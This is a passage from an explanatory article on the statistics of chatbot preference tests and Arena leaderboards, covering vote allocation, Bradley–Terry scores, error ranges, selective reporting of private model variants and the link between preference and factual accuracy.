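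Collecting several replies to each prompt makes the result more precise, but adding new prompts helps more. Miller gives an example in which a model answers questions of widely varying difficulty. Averaging two answers to each question reduces the variance of the model's score by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. Extra answers can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Doubling the number of questions requires as many answers as asking each question twice, but reduces the variance by half instead of a third.

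New prompts also have to differ enough from one another. In *Humanity's First Exam*, each of the 12 best models had a correlation of 0.09 to 0.20 between its results on the four variants in a group. By the clustering formula, the 544 tasks gave about as much information as 340 to 430 unrelated ones. Kelly and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole groups when they calculated their error ranges.

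### More prompts or more votes on each?

A tester with 400 votes could collect one vote on each of 400 prompts, or ten votes on each of 40. If every vote comes from a different person and votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the first design is equivalent to 400 independent votes and the second to about 210. Spreading the votes over as many prompts as possible is therefore better for estimating an overall win rate.

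Some research seems to support the opposite approach. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that for many common measures, even five to ten ratings per item are too few. They simulated comparisons between a model that matched human ratings perfectly and one that was slightly off. When they measured the average distance between a model's ratings and the human ones, p-values were lowest with many ratings on fewer items, sometimes as many as 100 per item.

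But Homan and colleagues found the opposite for "Wins," the share of items on which one model comes closer to the human ratings than the other. More items with fewer ratings each gave lower p-values. Extra ratings make each model's score on an item more exact, but they often don't change which model wins the item. For example, if the models' errors are 0.10 and 0.12, revising the first to 0.11 doesn't change the winner. "Wins" is the measure most like a win rate, so this result is more relevant to a preference test.

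The simulations treated ratings of different items as independent even if they came from the same person. Pandita and colleagues later removed this simplification and found that accounting for who gave each rating often increased the best number of ratings per item, because more raters per item also meant more raters overall. A preference test can add judges without repeating prompts by giving each new judge new prompts.

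Research on machine translation also supports using more items rather than more ratings per item. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, simulated repeated studies using nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. They recommend one rating per item when the budget is fixed, but note that other tasks may have different sources of noise. They also recommend giving every rater an equal share of the work and having the same rater assess all the systems' translations of a given text. In a pairwise test, the same judge automatically assesses both replies.

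Several votes on the same replies are still useful for measuring agreement or finding prompts that divide people. They may also be the only practical choice when good prompts are scarce, for example if a doctor has to write a realistic case for each one.

Using many prompts doesn't make up for having few judges. For *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected more than 120,000 comparisons of synthetic speech in ten Indian languages from over 1,900 people. They needed about 100 to 200 raters to closely reproduce the full ranking from a subset of the data. With 200 raters, they also needed about 500 different sentences to rank three systems and about 1,000 to rank five or seven.

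## How do votes become a ranking, and how much of the ranking is noise?

Comparing two chatbots only requires counting wins, but a leaderboard has to combine votes on hundreds of models, and many pairs of models have few votes or none. Arena combines the votes by giving each model a single score. Large differences between scores are reliable, but many adjacent models on the leaderboard are only a point or two apart, and their order is mostly noise.

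### From votes to strengths

Arena computes its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula in which a chatbot's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Suppose chatbots A, B and C have strengths of 9, 6 and 4. A should beat B in 9 of 15 comparisons, or 60%, and B should beat C in 6 of 10, also 60%. The formula predicts that A will beat C in 9 of 13, or 69%, even if nobody has compared A with C.

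The strengths are unknown, so software estimates them by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. With these values, each chatbot's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose there are 100 votes on each pair, and A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C only 60 times instead of the expected 69. A has 120 wins in total, B has 100 and C has 80. The fitted strengths predict that A beats B 57 times, B beats C 57 times and A beats C 63 times. These predictions match all three totals but miss each pairwise result by three votes. A leaderboard can therefore summarize many votes well and still mispredict a particular matchup.

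### What is an Arena point worth?

Arena reports strengths on a logarithmic scale that comes from chess, where a tenfold difference in strength is 400 points. A is about 70 points ahead of B in the example, B is 70 ahead of C, and A is 141 ahead of C. If one model is d points ahead of another, its expected win rate is:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Lead in Arena points | Expected win rate |
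|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Only the differences between scores are meaningful, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. Adding 100 points to every score would not change any prediction, so a score of 1,500 is not good or bad in itself.

The table assumes that every vote is decisive. Arena's usual ranking counts a tie as half a win for each model, so a 100-point lead there means that the stronger model's wins plus half the ties equal 64% of the votes. If a quarter of the votes are ties, that model wins about 69% of the decisive ones.

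### Where the error ranges come from

Near an even split, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 Arena points (6.95, to be more exact). After n votes the standard error of the win rate is 50/√n percentage points, which makes about 347/√n Arena points. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors each way:

error range ≈ ±681 / √n

A thousand votes therefore give about ±21.5 points, and 27,000 give about ±4. The formula assumes that every vote is decisive, that the opponents are about equally strong, and that their scores are already known.

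Arena's published ranges are close to this. The next table compares three entries from early September 2026 with two from Arena's own text table in mid-November. The September entries come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Entry | Votes | Range from the formula | Arena's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, coding, September | 1,274 | ±19 | ±17 |
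| First place, text, November | 4,273 | ±10.4 | ±10 |
| Claude Fable 5, text, September | 27,189 | ±4.1 | ±5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High), text, September | 72,099 | ±2.5 | ±4 |
| Sixth place, text, November | 84,375 | ±2.3 | ±3 |

With few votes, Arena's ranges are slightly narrower than the formula's, probably because half-points for ties vary less than wins and losses. With many votes, they are wider for three reasons. The opponents' scores are also estimates, and their uncertainty doesn't shrink when one model collects more votes. One-sided matchups provide less information per vote. Since July 2025, Arena has also given more weight to battles between rarely seen models.

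Until that month, Arena calculated its ranges by bootstrapping: it repeatedly drew thousands of votes at random from the real ones and recalculated the scores each time to see how much they varied. It now uses an equation that gives nearly the same ranges with far less computing. Huang, Shen and colleagues point out in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) that the bootstrap assumes votes are independent. If votes from the same person tend to be alike, the published ranges would be too narrow.

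A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it appears on the leaderboard, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). A thousand votes are enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank it precisely among models of similar strength. On the mid-November leaderboard, a range of 21.5 points either side of 1,480 would have covered 8th place to 64th.

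### How close are the leaders?

In early September 2026 Claude Fable 5 led the text table with 1507 ± 5, and Claude Opus 4.6 (High) was second with 1505 ± 4. If the errors are roughly independent, you can find the error range for the gap between two models by squaring their ranges, adding the squares and taking the square root. Here that gives ±6.4, so the two-point lead could easily be chance.

A true gap of two points is a win rate of 50.3%. If every vote were decisive, confirming that gap with 80% power would take roughly 237,000 head-to-head comparisons. Votes against other opponents also count, but they are less efficient. Measuring the gap entirely through opponents whose scores were already known would take four times as many votes in total, or about 474,000 for each model. In mid-November, no model in the top 300 had more than 194,909 votes. Confirming the gap would also be of little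 use, because a user who switched to the better model would get the preferred reply about six more times in every thousand comparisons.

By November 22, new models led Arena's ranking, with Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon second at 1,520. Confirming a true seven-point gap would take about 19,300 decisive head-to-head comparisons. Arena could collect that many, but the two leaders had probably had far fewer against each other. Earlier that month, the leader's range was ±10 and the runner-up's was ±5, which makes the range for the gap about ±11.

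Eight of September's top ten models were still in the top 15 on November 22, which allows a rough check of the score ranges published in September. None of the eight scores had moved by more than six points, and all were within those ranges. This is a weak check because the later scores include most of the earlier votes. Still, a model's rank can change a lot when its score barely does. Claude Fable 5's score fell by three points, but it dropped from first to sixth, mainly because higher-scoring models had joined the ranking.

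Ranks also make small differences look large where many models have similar scores. In mid-November, the 20th-ranked model had 1,487 points and the 50th had 1,471. The formula predicts that the 20th would beat the 50th in only 52.3% of comparisons. The top model was 87 points ahead of the 100th, which gives it a predicted win rate of 62% against that model.

### How does Arena show ties in the ranking?

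Besides a plain rank, Arena gives each model a rank spread, the best and worst places that the error ranges allow. Arena defines them as follows, with the comparison running over all the other models:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower end is above this model's upper end

worst rank = 1 + the number of models whose upper end is above this model's lower end

| Place in mid-November | Maker | Score | Error range | Rank spread |
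|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 | 1516–1536 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 | 1517–1527 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 | 1505–1517 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 | 1501–1513 | 3–10 |
| 8 | Anthropic | 1501 | 1497–1505 | 3–14 |

The leader's score interval ran from 1516 to 1536. No other model's interval started above 1536, so the leader's best rank is 1. Two other models' intervals ended above 1516, so its worst rank is 3. The range from best to worst rank can be very wide farther down the list. An Alibaba model in 43rd place, with 3,896 votes, had a range from 19th to 63rd.

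Arena counts too many models as tied because it treats any two with overlapping rank spreads as a tie. The first and eighth models are tied under this rule because both spreads include third place, although their scores are 25 points apart and their error ranges don't overlap. Two models can differ even when their error ranges do overlap. For example, the second and third models are 11 points apart, and the error range for that gap is about ±8, so an ordinary significance test would find a difference between them. To compare two particular models, it is better to calculate the error range for the gap between their scores than to look at their rank spreads.

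The rank spreads can also be too narrow. Each error range has a 5% chance of missing the model's true score, so about 21 of the 427 ranges probably do. A rank spread depends on many of these ranges and has no 95% guarantee of its own.

### Can two votes change the winner?

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they could delete from a ranking to change its leader. In a public set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, they needed to delete only two (0.003%) to make two preview versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. The paper is inconsistent about which version was originally first, but it reproduces both deleted votes, and in each one GPT-4-0125-preview lost to a much weaker model.

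One voter asked how to write Python classes that other people could install, and preferred Vicuna-13B's reply to GPT-4's. The other asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a student's CV, and preferred the reply from a small model, StripedHyena-Nous-7B. When Huang and colleagues showed the replies to GPT-5.1, it rated GPT-4's clearly more useful both times. The votes may have been careless or reflected unusual tastes.

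Because trying every possible set of deletions would take far too long, Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes, and recalculated the whole ranking to confirm that the order had changed.

To see why this worked, suppose a model has 5,000 votes and wins about 70% of them. Deleting one loss to an opponent it was expected to beat 90% of the time raises its score by about 0.16 points. Two such deletions raise it by 0.3 points, which can put the model in first place only if the leader is ahead by less than that. Raising the score by 50 points would take more than 300 deletions, all chosen to help the same model.

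Huang and colleagues' other tests support this explanation. When they removed every battle involving the runner-up, so that the leader's closest remaining rival was farther behind, they had to delete 38 votes to change first place. After they removed the models in second to fifth place, they had to delete 63. When they deleted votes at random instead of choosing the most influential ones, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials that each removed 1% of the votes, or about 575, and in 97% of trials that removed 0.1%.

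The result shows a near-tie at the top, which error ranges would also show, but it doesn't show that the whole ranking is arbitrary. The same method changed the top team in a professional basketball ranking by deleting 17 of 109,892 games, and few people would conclude from this that basketball results are meaningless.

A ranking that allows for error ranges was only slightly harder to change. In the Chatbot Arena data, deleting 29 votes changed which models shared first place. Any rule with a sharp boundary has this problem, because a small change in the votes can move a model across it.

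MT-Bench, the set of 80 fixed questions, was much more stable. Changing its top-ranked model required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and carefully designed questions may explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that MT-Bench had only six models, with larger gaps between them. Nobody has tested these explanations by having the same experts judge closely matched models.

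### When one number per model is not enough

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each chatbot has a single strength that applies against every opponent. So if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate against C must be at least as high as both A's win rate against B and B's win rate against C. Ameli and colleagues call this strong stochastic transitivity.

Voters' preferences can form a cycle, which a single score per model can't represent. For example, three equal groups of voters might rank three models, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Each model has the same total number of wins, so the fitted scores are equal and the formula predicts an even split for all three pairs. More votes would narrow the error ranges around these scores without improving the predictions.

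A single score also fails to describe models that are good at different tasks. In early September GPT-6 Astra entered Arena's web development table in first place with 1797 ± 24, 168 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, the leader of the text table. GPT-6 Astra joined the text table a few days later, but in mid-November no OpenAI model ranked above 23rd there. Even within the text table, the gap between the leaders depends on the prompts. On November 22 Gemini 4 Carbon was 7 points ahead overall but only 1 point ahead on prompts about software and IT.

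Arena publishes separate tables for such categories, including eight occupational fields added in November 2025. These tables are more relevant to a user with a particular task, but each has fewer votes. In a table for multi-turn conversations, the top model had 605 votes and a score of 1564 ± 25. No table can show how much an individual user's taste differs from the average.

The choice of opponents can change a model's score as well as its error range, because one number per model doesn't always predict the result of every matchup. In the earlier example, A beat C less often than the formula predicted, so A would score higher if most of its votes came from battles with B. Arena limits this effect by giving less weight to the most common matchups, but this widens the error ranges. Reweighting can't correct for everything that affects a score, such as companies privately testing several variants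 before they release one.

### Does a draw mean that two models are equally good?

Counting a tie as half a win for each model pulls their scores closer together. Tang and colleagues argue that this is usually a mistake, because a tie mostly reflects the prompt. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both answer correctly, so a tie is poor evidence that they are equally good.

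Researchers tested whether ratings predict votes better when they ignore draws. They used three sets of Arena votes in which 30% to 40% of the results were draws. Going through the votes in order, they predicted each result from the ratings so far and then updated the ratings. Their predictions improved slightly when the ratings ignored draws, even though draws were still among the results to predict. With a Bradley–Terry system, for example, accuracy on votes about AI search rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Omitting the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come simply from using less data.

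Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the models' ratings had little effect on draws, which were less likely only in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps, by 4% to 11%.

But some older theories of ties predict a similarly weak relationship. Ameli and colleagues describe Davidson's 1970 formula, which treats a tie as a third outcome that becomes less likely as the two models' strengths move apart. If equally strong models tie 35% of the time, the formula predicts a tie rate of 32% when one model is three times as strong as the other, a gap of 191 Arena points. This relative drop of about 9% is well within the range that Tang and colleagues observed. The relationship was stronger in Lee's older Arena data, where closely matched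 pairs had almost twice the median tie rate of pairs in general.

A single tie is weak evidence that two models are equal, though a high rate of ties may be somewhat better evidence. Some models seem to produce more ties than others. Ameli and colleagues found that formulas with one tie setting for all pairs of models had errors of more than 10% on ties. Letting the setting vary between models reduced the errors about a hundredfold.

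Tang and colleagues' result may not fully apply to Arena's current ranking. They updated ratings one vote at a time, so each tie immediately moved two scores, while Arena now fits all the votes together. In a joint fit, counting a tie as half a win for each model mainly compresses the scale, as Arena's table without ties shows. Leaving out ties, about a quarter of the leading models' votes, widened the gap between first and 100th place from 87 points to 113. The error ranges for the top two models also grew, from ±10 and ±5 to ±13 and ±7, but the first eight places stayed in the same order.

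## How does choosing what to report create false winners?

A p-value or an error range is correct only if the tester chose the prompts, the number of votes and the question before seeing any results. Otherwise, a test of two equally popular chatbots can produce a "significant" winner much more than 5% of the time. Even an honest tester can cause this without noticing, by stopping once one chatbot is ahead, testing many pairs or categories, dropping or rewriting prompts after reading the replies, or publishing only the striking results.

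### Stopping while one chatbot is ahead

Suppose a journalist keeps adding prompts until one chatbot leads by three rounds. Even if people like the two equally, this rule always produces a winner, after nine comparisons on average. The rule is a decent way to pick a chatbot, since one with a true win rate of 60% would come out ahead 77% of the time. But the three-round lead is not evidence that people prefer the winner, because the test would end with that lead whether or not they had a preference.

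Checking the p-value as votes come in causes a milder version of the same problem. If a tester checks ten times at evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the false-alarm rate is about 19% instead of 5% (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969, *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*). With ten separate experiments, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%, but each check here includes all the earlier votes, so the results tend to agree.

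Checking after every vote produces even more false winners. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) repeated the 1969 calculation for coin tosses by simulating 10,000 series for each maximum length. The false-alarm rate was about 10% by the 20th toss, 17% by the 50th, 23% by the 100th and 26% by the 150th. The rate rises more and more slowly but approaches 100%, so a tester who kept collecting votes indefinitely would eventually find a winner even between two equally good chatbots.

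Doctors running a drug trial have a good reason to look at the results early, because some of their patients may be getting the worse treatment. In 1974 Klim McPherson, who co-wrote the 1969 paper, published a table of stricter thresholds for them. According to Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*, a researcher who plans ten looks can keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.0107 at each look. McPherson also told researchers to fix the number and timing of the looks in advance.

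### Testing many pairs or categories

Ten chatbots make 45 pairs. If people like all ten equally and a newsroom collects separate votes on each pair, tests at the 5% level will produce about two false winners on average, with a 90% chance of at least one. An article about the most lopsided pair would probably describe a preference that doesn't exist.

Reporting results by category has the same effect. On April 27, 2026, Arena added one OpenAI model, gpt-5.5-high, to six leaderboards, including those for text, code, search and documents. If a model and its rival were equally good on six leaderboards with independent votes, the model would still score higher on at least one 98% of the time. The company could then truthfully announce that its model beat the rival in a category such as search.

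The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 45 pairs, a result needs a p-value below 0.05 / 45, or about 0.0011, which keeps the chance of any false winner at 5% or less. At this stricter threshold, detecting a 60% win rate with 80% power takes about 420 decisive comparisons per pair instead of 196.

Holm's method gives the same protection and sometimes finds more real differences. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 / 45, the next with 0.05 / 44, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods require counting every test, including those the tester looked at and found uninteresting.

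A tester who names one main comparison in advance can judge it at the full 5% threshold and present the other results as leads for a later test.

### Dropping or rewriting prompts

A tester may drop a prompt after deciding it was unfair. For example, the request for an email about the boiler may not have said whether the landlord had already replied, and one chatbot guessed wrong. But people look harder for flaws in a prompt when their favorite chatbot has just lost on it.

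Suppose two chatbots are equally good, and the tester drops one in five of the prompts on which chatbot A lost. In 100 comparisons, A's expected score changes from 50–50 to 50–40, which is still unconvincing. In 1,000 comparisons, it becomes 500–400, with a p-value below 0.001. Collecting more votes makes A's false win look more certain, because dropping losses shifts the win rate in A's favor and that shift doesn't average out.

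Rewriting prompts has a similar effect. If the tester rewords one in five of the prompts that A lost, asks both chatbots again and keeps the new verdict, A's expected win rate rises from 50% to 55%, because only A's losses are retested.

Blinding prevents most of this, since a tester who can't tell which reply is A's can't favor A when deciding what to drop. Some exclusions are reasonable, for example when an attachment fails to load for both chatbots. The tester should write down the rule for exclusions before collecting replies, and report the result with and without the excluded prompts if anyone might dispute their exclusion.

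### Publishing only the striking results

Even if every tester behaves perfectly, readers can still be misled, because tests that don't find a difference are less likely to be published. If 20 newsrooms each give two equally good chatbots seven prompts, there is about a 93% chance that at least one newsroom will get a score of 6–1 or 7–0.

A significance threshold doesn't solve the problem when the tests are small. Suppose 100 newsrooms each collect 20 comparisons on a different pair of chatbots. In 80 of the pairs people have no preference, and in 20 they prefer one chatbot 60% of the time. On average, about 3.3 of the 80 even pairs will reach significance by chance. The other 20 pairs will produce only about 2.5 significant results, because a test with 20 comparisons has little power. If the newsrooms publish only their significant results, more than half of the published winners will come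 from pairs in which people have no preference.

Visitors to the GPT-5 voting site chose whether to post their results on social media. Companies that test models privately on a public leaderboard can also choose which results to report.

### Meta's 27 private variants

Arena lets AI companies test unreleased models under code names, so a company can test several variants of a model, see the scores privately and release only the best one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often companies did this and how much it helped. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena, which the paper discloses.

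*The Leaderboard Illusion* draws on 5,864 battles, recorded from January to March 2025, in which the anonymous models were asked who had made them. It attributes 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, and ten to Google. It also attributes 16 models on the leaderboard for images to Meta. These attributions rely on replies such as "Llama, trained by Meta," and four of the 27 rest on only one or two replies. The abstract of the paper's conference version reports, without naming the company, that one provider tested 27 private variants and then released a model that took second place.

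Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they used a simulation to estimate how much Meta could have gained. They created a family of simulated variants with an average strength of 1,200 Arena points, generated votes for each, calculated their scores and kept the highest. In another simulation, a company whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger competitor by testing several variants while the competitor submitted only one.

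The revised paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box, but at about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text and an appendix. The conference abstract gives neither figure. The 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier version. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the paper, the original simulation contained no votes and drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width.

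Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

In its reply, Arena pointed out that the error ranges of the identical copies overlap. Overlap alone is a poor test, but testing the gap itself supports Arena. The ranges were about 21 points either side of each score, so the range for the gap is about ±30 points. Two identical copies would end up at least 17 points apart in about 27% of such experiments, so the result is ordinary noise.

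But a company that can choose which score to publish can benefit from ordinary noise alone. With ranges this wide, publishing the higher of two identical copies' scores adds about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap between the larger models is slightly wider than its error range of about ±34, so those two variants probably did differ.

### How much can luck add to the best score?

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, because a lucky score is more likely to be the highest. If all the variants are equally good, the expected excess is the standard error of one score times a factor that grows slowly with the number of variants. An Arena score based on n votes has a standard error of about 347 / √n points, which is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6.3 for 3,000.

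| Identical variants tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Arena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The table gives 14, but that treats every vote as decisive. If 30% to 40% of votes are ties, as in the Arena datasets that Tang and colleagues used, the scores vary less and the effect falls to 11 or 12 points. An appendix by Singh and colleagues gives 17.7 points for the same case, but its formula is an upper limit. So for identical variants the two sides roughly agree, and Arena's number looks about right.

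Eleven points is a small difference in quality, equivalent to a 51.6% win rate, but it can move a model many places up a crowded leaderboard.

Arena also argued that the excess "quickly goes to zero" as new users vote. Votes cast after the company has chosen its variant aren't affected by the selection, but if Arena pools them with the old ones, the excess shrinks only in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. With 3,000 private votes and 2,000 new ones, three-fifths of the excess remains, or about 7 of the 11 points. After 27,000 new votes, about 1 point remains. Counting only the new votes would remove the excess immediately. Arena can do this. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward, though its changelog doesn't explain why.

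### Luck or a better model?

Noise among identical variants can't explain a gain of 50 points. For the best of 20 variants to score 50 points above average, the standard deviation of their scores has to be about 27 points. That is roughly four times the noise from 3,000 votes, so most of the spread has to come from real differences between the variants. About 47 of the 50 points would then reflect the preferences of Arena's voters, and about 3 would be luck.

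The main disagreement is over whether those 47 points are a distortion. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that they aren't, because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job!" If the company releases the exact variant that won, its customers get a model that voters like better. This part of the gain is real, so fresh votes won't remove it.

Singh and colleagues have a stronger case about fairness. A company that knows it can test 27 variants has an advantage over one that submits a single model, and they found no private models from academic labs. They called this an unstated policy that favored a few companies. Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any company could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*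 counted more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

Testing private variants also gives a company users' prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to votes by people.

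### Arena's current rules

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish the score of every variant and limit the number that each company can test, for example to three at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test several variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints." Arena gives each variant an anonymous label and tests it until its score is stable or the company withdraws it. Arena then shares the result privately and removes the variant.

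If the company later releases a model that Arena tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes." The rules don't specify a number. In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to label scores provisional until they had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if more than ten models had been in testing at once.

Other rules are stricter. Neither Arena nor the company can stop the test of a public model once it begins, so neither can end it when the score happens to be high. Arena publishes the score at the end. A company can get a preliminary score on the leaderboard up to two weeks before a full public release, but it has to confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

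Readers of the leaderboard still can't tell whether a new model was a company's only candidate or the best of 27. The preliminary label is a useful warning, and waiting a few weeks for more votes has little downside.

### Fixing the plan and testing the winner again

A tester can prevent most false winners by writing a plan before collecting any replies. The plan should list the prompts, the number of comparisons, the main question, the treatment of ties and the reasons for excluding a prompt. Sending it to a friend creates a dated record. The tester can still explore the data afterward, as long as the report identifies which results were planned.

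When a test is meant to find the best of many candidates, selection is unavoidable, so the tester should test the winner again with new votes. Suppose a tester compares ten chatbots with the same rival, collecting 100 decisive votes on each, and all ten are as good as the rival. The one with the highest score will win about 58% of its votes on average. In a second test with 100 new votes, it will average 50%, because the tester chose it before seeing any of them. The tester should report the second result without pooling the two.

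### A test you can stop at any time

Some tests remain valid however often the tester looks at the results. One of the simplest uses the ratio

2ⁿ × w! × l! / (n + 1)!

where w is the number of wins for chatbot A, l is the number of losses and n is their sum. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. The tester updates the ratio after each decisive comparison and declares a difference if it ever reaches 20.

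The ratio compares two explanations of the votes. If people have no preference, any particular sequence of w wins and l losses in n votes has a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. If there is a preference of unknown size, and every win rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the probability of the sequence is w! × l! / (n + 1)!. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the formula. A ratio of 20 means the votes are 20 times as probable under the second explanation as under the first.

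For a series of straight wins, the formula simplifies to 2ⁿ / (n + 1):

| Straight wins | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 9.1 |
| 7 | 16 |
| 8 | 28.4 |

A therefore needs eight straight wins. A 6–0 result would already be significant in an ordinary test, so the freedom to stop at any time requires two extra wins in this case. If A wins the first seven comparisons and loses the eighth, the ratio drops from 16 to 3.6.

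You can also think of the ratio as the value of a bet that starts at one dollar. Each win for A multiplies the dollar by 2(w + 1) / (n + 2), and each loss multiplies it by 2(l + 1) / (n + 2), using the counts before the new vote. After seven wins and no losses, the multipliers are 1.78 and 0.22. The two multipliers always average exactly 1, so the bet makes no money on average if people have no preference. In that case, the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, as in the earlier betting test with multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8. Multiplying step by step also avoids large factorials, which soon cause an error in a spreadsheet.

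The test is cautious in long series. After 100 comparisons, it requires a score of 66–34, compared with 61–39 for an ordinary fixed-size test. A score of 60–40 gives a ratio of only 0.9. If the true win rate is 60%, the ratio takes roughly 250 comparisons on average to reach 20. The earlier betting test takes about 150, but its fixed multipliers were chosen to suit that win rate. The ratio takes longer because it has to estimate the win rate as votes arrive.

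The test still requires independent votes, and dropping the prompts that the favored chatbot lost will inflate the ratio, as it would any other measure. The win rate at the moment of stopping is likely to be exaggerated, since a lucky run often triggers the stop. Someone who runs the test on 45 pairs at once also needs a stricter threshold for each pair. Bonferroni's correction raises it from 20 to 20 × 45, or 900.

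## Does being preferred mean being better?

A well-run test can show almost beyond doubt that people prefer chatbot A's replies to chatbot B's, but collecting more votes won't show whether A's replies are more accurate, more useful or safer. Amanda Caswell of Tom's Guide, for example, preferred Claude's answer about the Earth's rotation, although ChatGPT's figure was closer to the truth.

How well votes track accuracy depends on how often judges notice mistakes. In a hypothetical test, chatbot A's replies are right but cautious, while chatbot B's are wrong but confident. Judges who notice B's mistake vote for A, and the rest vote for B 65% of the time because they like its confidence. If 40% of judges notice the mistake, A wins 61% of comparisons. If only 10% notice, A wins 41.5% and loses the test, although the replies haven't changed. A panel of housing lawyers and a panel of tenants could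 therefore pick different winners from the same emails about tenants' rights.

### How closely do votes follow the facts?

Developers train imitation models on another chatbot's replies so that they copy it. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that crowdworkers rated such models as highly as ChatGPT, but the models were less accurate on facts, having learned ChatGPT's style better than its knowledge.

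Evidence on a much larger scale comes from Arena, which added a ranking in July 2026 that takes factual accuracy into account. Software samples battles at random and extracts every claim that can be checked on the web. AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the reply with the higher average probability wins on facts. A Bradley–Terry model combines these results with people's votes, giving the factual results a weight of 25% by default.

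When replies are judged only on factual accuracy, one that makes no checkable claims never loses. It ties with a reply whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. A chatbot that refused every question would therefore do well on accuracy, but voters would mostly choose its opponent.

The audit covered more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. In the text battles, replies averaged five checkable claims, and 87% of the claims were true, so there were about two false claims for every three replies. If errors were spread randomly across claims, about half of all replies would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower, because a reply with one error is likely to have related ones.

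Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality. Claude models were generally better liked, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual. Most of the best-liked models lost points as the weight on factuality increased, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 lost a lot.

Some of that decline is expected whenever two measures are weakly related, because the models at the top of one will usually be closer to average on the other. The weak correlation means that a model's preference rank is a poor guide to its accuracy, but it doesn't mean that voters reward errors, which would tend to make the correlation negative. Nearly every company's models have become better liked over time, but only OpenAI's became steadily more factual.

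A more direct measure would be how often voters chose the more accurate reply in the audited battles. Model averages can't show this, because a model can be popular for its poems even if it is inaccurate about history.

The factuality score averages the claims, so a wrong publication date counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a factual claim as one that is true according to verifiable information from credible online sources. A reply can meet that standard in every sentence and still give bad advice. Visitors also see the ordinary leaderboard unless they switch on the factuality ranking.

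### Separating style from substance

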